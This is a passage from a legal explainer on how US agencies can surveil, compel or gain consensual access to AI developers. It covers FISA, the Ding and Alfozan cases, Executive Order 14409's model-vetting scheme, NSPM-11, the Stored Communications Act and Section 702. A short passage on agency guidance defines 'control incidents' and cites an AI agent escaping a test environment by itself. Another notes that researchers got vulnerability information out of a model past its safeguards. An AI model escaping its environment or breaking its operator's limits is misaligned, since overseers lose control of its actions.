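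FISA also forbids the court to treat a US person as an agent of a foreign power "solely" because of activities protected by the First Amendment. The court can't find that an engineer is an agent just because she publicly argues for sharing research with China. But because of the word "solely", the government can still use her speeches alongside other evidence, such as secret payments.

A federal officer, usually an FBI agent, swears to the facts in the application. A senior national security official, often the FBI director, certifies that obtaining foreign intelligence is a significant purpose of the surveillance and that ordinary techniques could not reasonably obtain it. The Attorney General or one of a few senior deputies then approves the application, and a judge of the FISA Court decides whether to grant it. In an emergency, the Attorney General can authorise surveillance first and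 apply to the court within seven days.

| | FISA order | Criminal wiretap order | Criminal search warrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the judge must find | Probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and has a link to the phone, account or property | Probable cause that someone is committing a listed crime and that the tap will pick up communications about it | Probable cause that the place holds evidence of a crime |
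| Duration | Up to 90 days for a US person and up to a year for some other targets; renewable | Up to 30 days; renewable | Agents normally have 14 days to carry out the search |
| When the target finds out | Usually never, unless the government uses the evidence against them | Usually within 90 days of the tap's end | Usually at the time of the search |

The criminal route suits a case heading for trial. Trade secret theft is one of the crimes that can justify a wiretap, and the defence can see and challenge the wiretap application. Agents have to use this route when they have good evidence of a theft but little sign that a foreign government is involved.

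FISA suits cases where the FBI wants to watch a foreign intelligence service for months without alerting it. The government can still prosecute afterwards, because gathering foreign intelligence need only be a significant purpose of the surveillance. But judges almost never let a defendant see the FISA application, so defence lawyers rarely get to scrutinise it.

### What the FBI can tell the company

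Under the Justice Department's guidelines, one purpose of a national security investigation is to warn private organisations. Agents may disclose information when necessary to protect property, prevent a crime or a threat, or further an investigation. An agent could therefore tell an AI developer's head of security that a named engineer had been meeting a foreign intelligence officer, and ask for the engineer's access logs.

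The FBI does not have to give such a warning, and agents may prefer to say nothing while they find out whom the engineer reports to. Other laws may limit what they can share. Grand jury material is secret, the company's staff may lack clearance for classified information, and FISA restricts the use of information collected under it. The company might therefore get a name and very little evidence. The FBI cannot order it to dismiss anyone, so the company would have to decide for itself whether to suspend the employee.

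A developer cannot have the FBI vet its entire workforce. The guidelines recognise the FBI's role in background checks "under federal personnel security programs", which would cover an engineer who needed a security clearance for government work. They also let the FBI make background inquiries for a foreign government if the person consents, but they do not provide for this service to private American employers. To open an assessment, the FBI would need a purpose connected with crime, national security or foreign intelligence. The Justice Department's rules on the use of race would also restrict checking every employee born in China.

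The FBI can help in narrower ways, such as explaining how foreign services recruit engineers, assessing where the company is vulnerable and following up on a report about a particular employee. The company remains responsible for its own hiring.

### Linwei Ding and Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and became a permanent resident in 2021, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. He was therefore a US person when he started copying Google's files in May 2022. Over about a year he uploaded more than 2,000 pages to a personal cloud account, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. The pages described the chips and software that Google uses to train large AI models.

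During the same period, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began founding another, Zhisuan. He told investors he could adapt Google's technology to build his own AI supercomputer. He resigned from Google within two weeks of downloading the files to his own computer in December 2023. FBI agents searched his home under a criminal warrant the following month, according to his indictment.

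A grand jury indicted Ding in March 2024 on four counts of trade secret theft. A second indictment, in February 2025, charged him with seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Both are crimes under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, but each requires proof of a different intent.

For trade secret theft, which carries up to ten years in prison, prosecutors must show that the defendant intended to benefit someone other than the owner and intended or knew that the theft would injure the owner. For economic espionage, which carries up to 15 years, they must show that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, or an organisation or agent working for one.

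Ding argued that the espionage charge could not apply because no foreign government had sponsored the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria disagreed, Courthouse News reported. The statute requires that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, so prosecutors did not have to show that Beijing had asked for the files or even knew about them.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts. Judge Chhabria upheld the trade secret convictions in June. He wrote that there was "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). In August he acquitted Ding of economic espionage.

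Chhabria acquitted Ding largely because of timing. Ding had applied for a Shanghai government talent programme in late 2023, and prosecutors argued that he had also meant to help two entities that the Chinese government controlled. However, the counts concerned what he intended or knew between May 2022 and April 2023, when he was uploading the files. Chhabria found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes him as writing that by late 2023 Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

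In September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. This was above the recommended range of zero to six months, which the judge thought did not reflect the seriousness of the theft. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* reported that Ding must also pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. He is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

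Prosecutors can win economic espionage cases. The Second Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court in New York, upheld the conviction of Xiaoqing Zheng, a former General Electric engineer, for conspiring to commit economic espionage. But evidence that justifies an investigation may be far from enough to convict. Ding's dealings with Chinese start-ups gave the FBI good reason to ask whether a government was involved, though prosecutors failed to prove that he meant to help a government when he took the files.

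### Abdulrahman Alfozan and OpenAI

The case against Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, has not reached trial. According to Hindustan Times' *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device* (2026), the criminal complaint alleges that around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room.

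The complaint relies on circumstantial evidence. Security cameras filmed Alfozan near the room, which he had no authority to enter. He had asked a workplace tool where executives sat and held meetings. Someone had also used a chatbot account connected with his wife to ask how to build and conceal a recorder.

The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October. The complaint charges him with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. That crime is in the same 1968 law that regulates criminal wiretaps. It requires no foreign connection, so agents could arrest him within about ten days of the discovery without first establishing whether he was working for anyone.

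The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* noted that the complaint does not allege spying. In a later filing, prosecutors wrote that the engineer's conduct was criminal whether he wanted to enrich himself, help a foreign government, "or both". Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, went further in public, saying that the incident showed "the lengths that people will go to" to overtake the United States in AI, Frudd reported in The Epoch Times.

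Prosecutors have since described many contacts between Alfozan and Saudi officials. They say an unnamed member of the royal family tried to recruit him for an AI project, and a Saudi military official paid for the tickets his wife and baby used to leave the country the day after his arrest. They also say he was in touch with the Saudi communications minister and looked for internal details of OpenAI's meetings with the minister's department, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian summary of Financial Times reporting.

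These contacts are a good reason to investigate a foreign connection, but they do not show that Saudi Arabia asked for the recordings or received them. Alfozan had helped connect Saudi and Silicon Valley technology circles, and he hosted a round table that the minister attended, so some of the contact may have been ordinary networking.

Prosecutors say agents also found more than 160 hours of recordings on his laptop, including at least one meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government. They allege that he uploaded some of the files to Dropbox and used AI to transcribe recordings, according to UA.News' *US prosecutors link former OpenAI employee to Saudi Arabian authorities* (2026). If true, this would make it hard to explain the recorder as a single experiment, but it would not show whom the recordings were for.

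Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. His lawyers say the government has produced no evidence that he worked for Saudi intelligence, and they call him an overly curious tinkerer. He had lived in the United States for 15 years and held a green card since 2020, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*. The green card makes him a US person, so the FBI would have to meet FISA's stricter test to target him. OpenAI said it had no indication that anyone had improperly accessed its model weights, source code or customer data.

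A magistrate judge refused Alfozan bail in October because he might flee. Chhabria, who had acquitted Ding of economic espionage two months earlier, then questioned whether Alfozan should stay in custody without evidence for a more serious charge. Alfozan was free on bond by late November (Combs, 2026, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*). In early December prosecutors were asking the court to revoke his $1 million bond, while his lawyer said he had obeyed its conditions (Focal News, 2026, *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ*). Prosecutors say they may bring further serious charges.

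### How these investigations go wrong

The best-documented failure of an individual FISA order comes from a case unrelated to AI. In October 2016 the FISA Court let the FBI monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign, as a suspected Russian agent, and it renewed the order three times. The Justice Department's Inspector General (2019), in *Review of Four FISA Applications*, found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications.

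The applications cited Page's past contacts with Russian intelligence officers as grounds for suspicion, but omitted that he had been an approved CIA contact from 2008 to 2013 and had told the agency about some of his contacts with the Russians. The FBI also relied on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer, even after one of Steele's main sources contradicted parts of them. Before the last renewal, an FBI lawyer, Kevin Clinesmith, altered an email to say that Page had not been a CIA source, and he later pleaded guilty to making a false statement. The Justice Department conceded that it had lacked probable cause for at least the last two of the four orders.

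The Inspector General found no evidence in documents or testimony that political bias had led the FBI to seek the surveillance. A wider audit in 2020 suggested that careless applications were common. FBI agents are supposed to keep a file of documents that support every fact in an application. Auditors picked 29 applications, could not obtain the files for four, and found apparent errors or unsupported facts in all the other 25. The Justice Department replied that very few of the errors were material and that none invalidated an order. In 2024 Congress tightened the requirements for sworn statements and restricted the use of press reports and political research in applications.

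An engineer at an AI company would be in the same position as Page. She would not know about the application, so she could not tell the judge that her employer had approved the trip to Riyadh or that the unexplained payment came from her aunt. The court therefore depends on the FBI to include facts in the application that weaken its case.

The China Initiative went wrong in a different way. The Justice Department launched it in November 2018 to fight Chinese economic espionage, including trade secret theft, but prosecutors also charged academics who had failed to disclose Chinese affiliations or funding. *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess* (Guo, Aloe and Hao, 2021), an MIT Technology Review investigation, identified 77 cases with more than 150 defendants. Only 19 of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese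 heritage, and about a quarter had been convicted. The conviction rate makes the initiative look weaker than it was, because some cases were still pending and some defendants were in China, beyond the reach of American courts.

The cases against researchers were the most troubling. In January 2021, prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, with hiding Chinese ties from the Energy Department. They dropped the case a year later after learning that the department had not required him to disclose those ties. Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, lost his job after the FBI arrested him. At his trial, an FBI agent admitted using false information about him during the investigation. The jury could not agree on a verdict, a judge then acquitted him, and the university later offered him his job back.

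Some cases against academics collapsed, but a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, of lying to investigators about his links to China and of tax offences. Prosecutors did not charge him with passing secrets to China.

The Justice Department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who ran its National Security Division, said his review had not found that prejudice drove the programme's decisions. He accepted that grouping cases under China's name had created a harmful impression that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to the country. He said his division would supervise research cases more closely and consider whether civil or administrative penalties were enough. He also said the threat from the Chinese government was real and prosecutions for espionage and trade secret theft would continue. The department indicted Ding two years later.

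## Access with the company's agreement

An agency with no grounds for a warrant or a FISA order can still ask an AI developer to cooperate. If the company agrees, many of the rules on searches and surveillance no longer block access, because they mostly restrict agencies that act without permission.

### What consent changes

Section 2.3 of Executive Order 12333 lets an agency collect information with the consent of the person concerned, so an AI developer can agree to share information about itself. This removes one of the main obstacles for the NSA and the CIA, which is the ban on collecting foreign intelligence inside the United States to learn about a US person's domestic activities. The ban does not cover information the company provides by agreement. NSA staff can therefore accept a developer's invitation to study a training run in California.

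A company's consent also lets agencies use more techniques. For example, an NSA engineer may inspect a developer's server room if the company lets her in, which she could not otherwise do. The Fourth Amendment likewise allows a search without a warrant when someone with authority over the place freely agrees to it.

However, consent does not give an agency a new mission. A company cannot waive the CIA's statutory bar on internal security functions, so the CIA could not check whether engineers were loyal even if their chief executive asked it to. The NSA still needs a reason within its missions or an instruction from the President.

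A company also cannot consent for other people. The flaw in SHAMROCK was that the telegraph companies gave the government their customers' messages without their customers' consent.

Section 2.7 of Order 12333 lets intelligence agencies contract with American companies for goods and services, and they need not reveal their sponsorship if they have an authorised intelligence purpose. The CIA can therefore license a model to summarise foreign newspapers, and the NSA can pay a developer to install one on a classified network. The contract determines whether the agency receives a copy of the model's weights or only the right to send queries, and whether the developer can read those queries. An agency that wants to contract with a university must first get the consent of appropriate university officials.

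### How Executive Order 14409 works

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, contains the government's main scheme for seeing new models before their release. President Trump signed it on 2 June 2026. In April, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with an advanced ability to find and exploit flaws in software. The company gave it only to selected partners at first, to let them strengthen their defences. The order's access scheme covers only the dangers of this kind of hacking ability.

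The scheme starts with a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop it and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer isn't guaranteed to see its model's results. As hightechir pointed out in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, a company also has to approach the government to find out whether its model is above the threshold, because the threshold is secret.

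The NSA director makes the final decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, CISA's director and others, but it is unclear what that decision covers. Read literally, the order says that the director decides where the threshold lies and "the Federal Government" decides whether a particular model has reached it. Commentators generally assume that the director makes both decisions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because no experts outside the agencies could catch an error. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models first and leave the final decision to the government.

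Under the order, if a model reaches the threshold, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners may get the model well before the public does. Press reports often shorten the timing to 30 days before release, without specifying that this means release to partners.

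The order makes access subject to "appropriate" terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The security terms matter to a developer because someone who copied the weights from a government computer could run the model without paying for years of research, and might remove its safeguards. The terms on use could let the NSA test whether a model can break into a network but forbid it from using the model against a real one. The order leaves the wording of all these terms to the framework that the agencies were to design. A separate criminal law, the Trade Secrets Act, punishes federal employees who disclose a company's secrets without legal authority.

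Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer that never contacts the government therefore breaks no rule in the order. The clause stops officials from treating section 3 as a source of licensing power, but they can still use powers they have under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Section 5 also prevents companies from enforcing the order in court.

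### A timeline for an invented model

Suppose an American developer is about to finish Heron, a model that writes software and is unusually good at breaking it, and decides to take part in the scheme. The dates are invented but follow the order's steps.

| Date | What happens | What the order fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | The developer asks whether Heron is a covered frontier model | The developer chooses whether and when to ask |
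| 22 January | After classified tests, officials decide that it is | No deadline for the decision and no appeal |
| 1 February | The government gets access under a confidentiality agreement | Up to 30 days before the planned release to other trusted partners |
| February | The developer and officials agree on a list of partners | No criteria for choosing them |
| 3 March | The partners get Heron | This is 30 days after access began |
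| 14 April | The developer releases Heron to the public | No waiting period between partners and public |

The order does not resolve several problems that could easily come up. Suppose the developer retrains Heron on 20 February to fix a bug, and it becomes better at hacking. Officials might want to restart the 30 days, but the order does not specify whether they can. Officials might instead ask on 2 March for two more weeks. The developer could refuse without breaching the order, and the government would need some other legal power to delay the release.

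De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the review should have a maximum length and that the developer should be free to release its model when time runs out. To restrict the model for longer, officials would have to name the law that let them and explain why. That would make "up to 30 days" a limit that a developer could plan around.

### The unpublished framework

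The agencies finished the framework in early August, and the White House invited companies to a meeting about it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House told Semafor that it had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not plan to publish the details. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic points that remained unclear, including which models it covered.

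Some of the content has leaked. Politico's sources said the vetting would apply only to top-tier American products and would exempt cheaper ones. ExecutiveGov (2026) reported that in August the White House told leading developers it would also exclude open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and alter.

The exclusion makes some legal sense, because the NSA needs nobody's agreement to download a model that is already public. It makes less sense for security, because a developer cannot recall downloaded copies of an open-weight model the way it can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. Checking an open-weight model before release is therefore more valuable than checking it afterwards.

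The NSA wants more access than the order offers. At an event in Maryland on 27 August, its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that the agency wanted "access to all the models". He also said that a human would always have to check that its use of them complied with the law. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, noted that Kosiba did not name the companies taking part in the testing programme, or confirm whether any developer had shown the NSA an unreleased model or whether the arrangement was fully running.

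Kosiba seems to have been talking about both buying and testing models, which need different agreements. The NSA can buy a model for its daily work under section 2.7 like any other customer, long after the public release. For testing under Order 14409, it needs early access to a model that may still be changing. If the NSA uses a service on the company's computers, the company may be able to see the agency's queries, but it can't see how the agency uses a model on the agency's own machines.

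There is better evidence about which companies cooperate with the Commerce Department, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests models before release. The blog post *CAISI is becoming the frontier-model checkpoint* (2026) lists agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *We hope to sign the agreement soon* (Hale, 2026) reports that in June the White House was pressing Meta to submit its models for review too. None of this proves that the same companies give models to the NSA.

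Another voluntary deal, the White House accord of September 2026, has a public list of participants: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The milestones in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) concern the companies' internal controls, auditors and board committees, but do not mention access for intelligence agencies.

### The June memorandum

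Three days after Order 14409, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers how military and intelligence agencies should acquire and use AI. It directs agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff quickly and to buy from several suppliers to avoid depending on one.

Section 4(c), the part most relevant to access, gave the Defense and Energy Departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA director until early October to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to help protect their technology. The threats it mentions include malicious distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a better one. The agencies may share intelligence about threats, work with the companies to test their defences, do research with them and help secure their data centres.

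The list also includes "assisting with personnel vetting", which is legally the most awkward item. A company can agree to let the NSA inspect its firewall, but it can't consent on an engineer's behalf to the agency collecting information about her debts or relatives. Unless she consents herself, the agency needs another ground in its procedures for collecting that information. If the company has an intelligence contract, the rules on contractors' employees may provide one. Otherwise the safest forms of help are general, such as teaching the company's security staff how to check a candidate's employment history. The memorandum can't provide the missing ground, because it requires agencies to carry it out "consistent with applicable law".

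The memorandum also affects companies that already sell to the government. Agencies must ensure that no supplier can switch off, degrade or materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year. A company can still refuse to sell to the NSA, but one that already has a contract could lose it for some kinds of refusal.

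### The NSA's centre and the Commerce Department's

Section 4(c) assigns the NSA's partnership work to its AI Security Center, which the agency set up in 2023 to help protect AI systems from attack. CAISI, at the Commerce Department, is a civilian body with a broader interest in how models behave. Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so the NSA's unit is now the Super Intelligence Security Center and CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

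Order 12333's restrictions apply to the NSA's centre, because the NSA is an intelligence agency, but not to the Commerce Department's CAISI. A developer that wants the government to test its model without involving a spy agency might therefore prefer CAISI, although it should check whether the agreement lets the department pass on the results.

Order 14409 makes the NSA director responsible for the classified benchmark and requires only that the Commerce Department be consulted. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that CAISI should lead the evaluations instead, because it is part of the institute that already has the government's capacity for testing models.

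CAISSI would need more resources to do that. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISSI had about $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and that it had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some observers thought this might bring the centre more money and influence, while others feared that politics would shape its findings.

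In October the two centres and CISA jointly published ten practices for companies to follow when AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, do something seriously wrong during training or testing. One practice is to share information about such incidents voluntarily with both centres. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that the document defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break its operator's limits. The definition excludes actions caused by a hostile outsider's instructions. The NSA's centre would therefore invite a developer to report an agent that escaped from a test environment by itself, even though no foreign power was involved.

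### What a company can and cannot hand over

A developer can generally share what belongs to it, including its models and the logs of its own tests, but the law restricts sharing its customers' conversations. Section 2702 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, part of the Stored Communications Act of 1986, generally bars a company that offers communication or computing services to the public from disclosing the contents of customers' communications to anyone. It also bars the company from giving the government customer records, such as names and login times.

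| Material | Can the company volunteer it to an agency? |
|---|---|
| The model's weights, or access to the model | Yes, subject to its contracts with others |
| Logs of tests by its own staff | Yes, but it should first remove any customer data |
| Employees' messages on its internal systems | Usually; section 2702 covers services offered to the public, though other privacy rules may apply |
| Customers' chats and uploaded files | Generally no |
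| Customers' names, payment details and login records | Generally no |
| Statistics that identify no customer | Usually |

Section 2702 protects foreigners as well as Americans. If the NSA suspects that a hacker in Shanghai is using a Californian company's chatbot, the company cannot give the agency his chats just because the agency wants them for foreign intelligence.

There are several exceptions:

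- **Consent.** The company may disclose a communication if its sender or recipient agrees. An engineer at a bank could ask for her chats to go to the FBI. A vague line in the terms of service is a weaker basis, and a court might not accept it as consent.
- **Emergencies.** The company may tell a government agency what it needs to know if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury and that disclosure cannot wait. A user's plan to attack a school tomorrow would qualify, but a general worry about what a foreign army might do with AI would not.
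- **Protecting itself.** The company may disclose what it must to protect its rights or property, for example if someone is using an account to steal its weights. This does not cover handing over a month of unrelated chats in case they are useful.
- **Evidence of crime.** If the company comes across a message by accident and it appears to concern a crime, it may give the message to a law enforcement agency. That includes the FBI but not the CIA. A company that searches every chat for the FBI would struggle to call what it finds accidental.

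The law also lets companies report child sexual abuse material and comply with valid legal demands. A customer can sue a company that knowingly breaks the rules.

A law from 1986 may not fit chatbots well. Congress was thinking of email, which a provider carries from one person to another. A chatbot user sends her message to the company's own system, so the company could argue that it is the intended recipient and may disclose what it receives. The part of the law on computing services protects only data that the company holds solely to store or process for the customer, and a company that also trains models on users' chats may not meet that condition. A business customer whose contract forbids such training has a stronger claim to protection. Until the courts settle this, a cautious company would treat all its customers' chats as protected.

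These limits also affect model testing. A developer that wants to show the NSA how people have tried to make Heron write malware could describe the methods or have its staff recreate them in a new test. But if it copied 500 customers' chats into the test log, the customers would still be protected, even if the developer called the chats test data.

### How voluntary is it?

In the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the administration promised to work "hand-in-hand with American industry." Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department forced a leading developer to suspend its newest models.

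On 12 June, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter restricting exports of Mythos 5 and of Fable 5, a version with more safeguards that Anthropic had just released to the public. The company would need a licence before making either model available to any foreign person anywhere, possibly including its own foreign employees. Amazon researchers had found a way to get information from Fable about software vulnerabilities, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*. Anthropic cut off all users, including Americans, to be sure of complying.

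The government never published the letter, which reportedly relied on the Export Control Reform Act and rules about foreign military intelligence, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. A second letter on 26 June made an exception for certain trusted partners, and Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards. De Mooy describes this as a 19-day shutdown, which is right for Fable, but Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions after it returned.

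Next, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and said the government had asked it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given the company the "green light" for a wider release. By then, *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) had already used the label that many critics would use.

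The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) makes the fullest case for this view. The think tank, which is strongly critical of Trump, argues that officials now decide what standards a model must meet, who sees it first and when the public gets it. A company that has watched the government shut down a competitor's product will not treat the next request as optional. Adam Conner, who wrote the paper, adds that Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Defense Department, which was trying to label it a supply chain risk. He also worries that officials could secretly favour one political party by making it a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the other.

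The episodes are better evidence of pressure than of "licensing". Both happened before the agencies had finished the framework. The Commerce Department sent the letter to Anthropic under export law, and Conner does not show that Anthropic had refused to let the government test its models. He also accepts that the restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate. OpenAI complied with a request, and nobody has identified a law that would have forced it to. De Mooy likewise concludes that Order 14409 gives the government no power to make companies hand over their models.

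The export restrictions do not legally contradict the order's promise not to require licences, because section 3(c) limits only what section 3 authorises. Conner nevertheless calls them a "stark contradiction" of that promise, and the legal distinction may matter little to a company deciding whether to cooperate. The company needs to know what will happen if it refuses, and the government showed in June that it could close off a model's foreign market with a letter.

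A company's consent may still be valid under pressure of this kind. In *Schneckloth v. Bustamonte* (1973), the Supreme Court held that consent to a search must be voluntary and not the result of duress or coercion, "express or implied". A developer that shares a model because it wants to keep a government contract has probably still consented. It would have a better case that its consent was involuntary if officials had threatened to use export controls against it for refusing a search, particularly if they had no other reason to use those controls.

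The secrecy makes it harder to judge how much pressure there is. The administration has not explained in any detail why it will not publish the framework. A Semafor columnist defended the secrecy, arguing that the scheme gives the government a head start on new tools for cyber attack and defence, which it would naturally keep private, and that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe anyway. This is a reasonable argument for classifying the tests, but a poor one for hiding how long a review can last, how to challenge a decision or how officials choose the trusted partners, of which De Mooy counted roughly 100. She points out that export rules have long combined public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, with secret methods of assessment.

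Other critics think the scheme is too weak. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues that AI companies can walk away from voluntary review at any time, and proposes mandatory vetting with the power to block a dangerous model. Its criticism is of CAISI's testing, but Order 14409 formally leaves developers just as free to refuse. The risk of refusing depends on the company. A small developer with only American customers and no government contracts could probably refuse the NSA without much risk, but all the leading developers have users abroad.

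## Compelling a company, and intercepting its traffic abroad

If an American AI developer cannot legally volunteer a foreign customer's chats, an agency that wants them must compel the company to hand them over or intercept them elsewhere. The government's main power to compel companies has been Section 702 of FISA. Congress let it lapse in June 2026, but companies must still obey directives they had received by then.

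### How Section 702 works

Congress passed Section 702 in 2008. It lets agencies pick their own targets under a set of rules that a judge approves for a year, whereas an ordinary FISA order requires a judge to approve the specific target.

Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit a certification to the FISA Court that describes the kinds of foreign intelligence they want, along with rules for choosing targets and for handling and searching what they collect. The Director's office's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) lists four topics the court had approved by the end of 2025: foreign governments and related entities, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, and drug trafficking. The court sometimes refuses. In February 2025 it rejected the application on drugs because the NSA's and the CIA's rules did not spell out FISA's stricter test for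 information about US persons. It approved an amended version in April.

None of the four topics is AI. A state-run laboratory in Beijing could fall under the topic of foreign governments, but a private hacker with no government backing would not obviously fit any of the four. The court approved new certifications in March 2026 and the government has not published them, so the list of topics may have changed.

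Next, an analyst at the NSA or the FBI picks an email address, phone number or similar identifier. She must explain in writing why she believes its user is a foreigner abroad who is likely to have, receive or send foreign intelligence on an approved topic. The user need not be a spy or a criminal. No judge reviews the choice, though Justice Department lawyers check the NSA's choices afterwards. ODNI estimates that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, a fifth more than the year before. FISA orders that require probable cause covered about 606 targets that year.

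The agencies may not target anyone in the United States, or a US person anywhere. They also may not target a foreigner abroad in order to reach a particular, known person in the United States, which lawyers call reverse targeting. An analyst can't target a man in Toronto to read the messages of his sibling, an engineer in San Francisco. FISA's definition of "person" includes companies, so she also can't target a British employee in London to study the California AI company he works for. But if the man in Toronto is a genuine target, the NSA will collect what the engineer writes to him.

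The company then receives a directive, a written order to help with the collection and keep it secret. The government pays the company's costs, and the company is immune from lawsuits for complying.

Finally, the company delivers the data from the chosen accounts. The government can also make telecoms companies give it access to the "backbone" of the internet (Grayer, *FISA*, CNN, 2026). Chats with a model normally cross the internet encrypted, so the government would learn much more from the AI company than from intercepting that traffic.

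Suppose an official in a foreign defence ministry uses a Californian company's chatbot to draft a plan for buying missiles. The NSA could target his account under the certification on foreign governments and require the company to hand over his chats. If he pasted in an email from an American supplier, the NSA would get that too.

### Can a chatbot company receive a directive?

Only an "electronic communication service provider" can receive one. The statute lists several kinds of company that qualify, and a chatbot company fits some better than others.

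| Kind of provider | Does it include a chatbot company? |
|---|---|
| A telecommunications carrier | No, unless the company also runs a network |
| A service that lets users send or receive electronic communications | Yes if users can message each other; arguable if they can only write to the model |
| A service that offers the public computer storage or processing | Probably |
| Any other communication service provider with access to communications | Arguable, because the chatbot must be a "communication service" |
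| Since 2024, any other service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications | Almost certainly |

A prompt to a model is very probably an electronic communication under FISA. The statute borrows its definition from criminal wiretap law, which covers any transfer of "signs, signals, writing, images, sounds, data, or intelligence of any nature" over a wire or similar system and does not require the recipient to be human.

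It is harder to decide whether the company provides a communication service. In 2005 a federal court in New York held that the airline JetBlue did not, even though customers sent it messages through its website, because it sold flights and only used the internet to do so. A chatbot company could similarly argue that it sells answers and only uses the internet to deliver them, and that it is itself the other party to the conversation. The government would reply that the company's business is processing text that users send it, which makes it a computing service even if it isn't a communication service. I expect the government would win, particularly against a company that stores users' files and past chats.

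The 2024 addition to the definition of a provider makes the argument less important. In 2022 an unnamed company persuaded the FISA Court that it was not a provider and did not have to obey a directive. The court's appeals panel, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, agreed in 2023 and left it to Congress to fill any gap. The New York Times later reported that the company ran a data centre. In April 2024 Congress expanded the definition to include anyone with access to equipment "that is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications, with exceptions mainly for hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants.

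Goitein (2026), a critic of the programme from the Brennan Center for Justice, told Congress that the change lets the government compel "a dizzying range" of American companies. Read literally, it does, and would seem to cover both an office landlord with access to the building's routers and a firm that rents computers to an AI start-up. The government could therefore go to the start-up's landlord or data centre without telling the start-up.

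While Congress was debating the change, the Justice Department promised to use the new wording only for the type of company in the court case. If the department keeps that promise, it could compel a chatbot company only if the company fit one of the older categories. But the promise is not in the statute, and a different administration made it. The telegraph companies in SHAMROCK had a similar problem when Forrestal told them he could not bind his successors.

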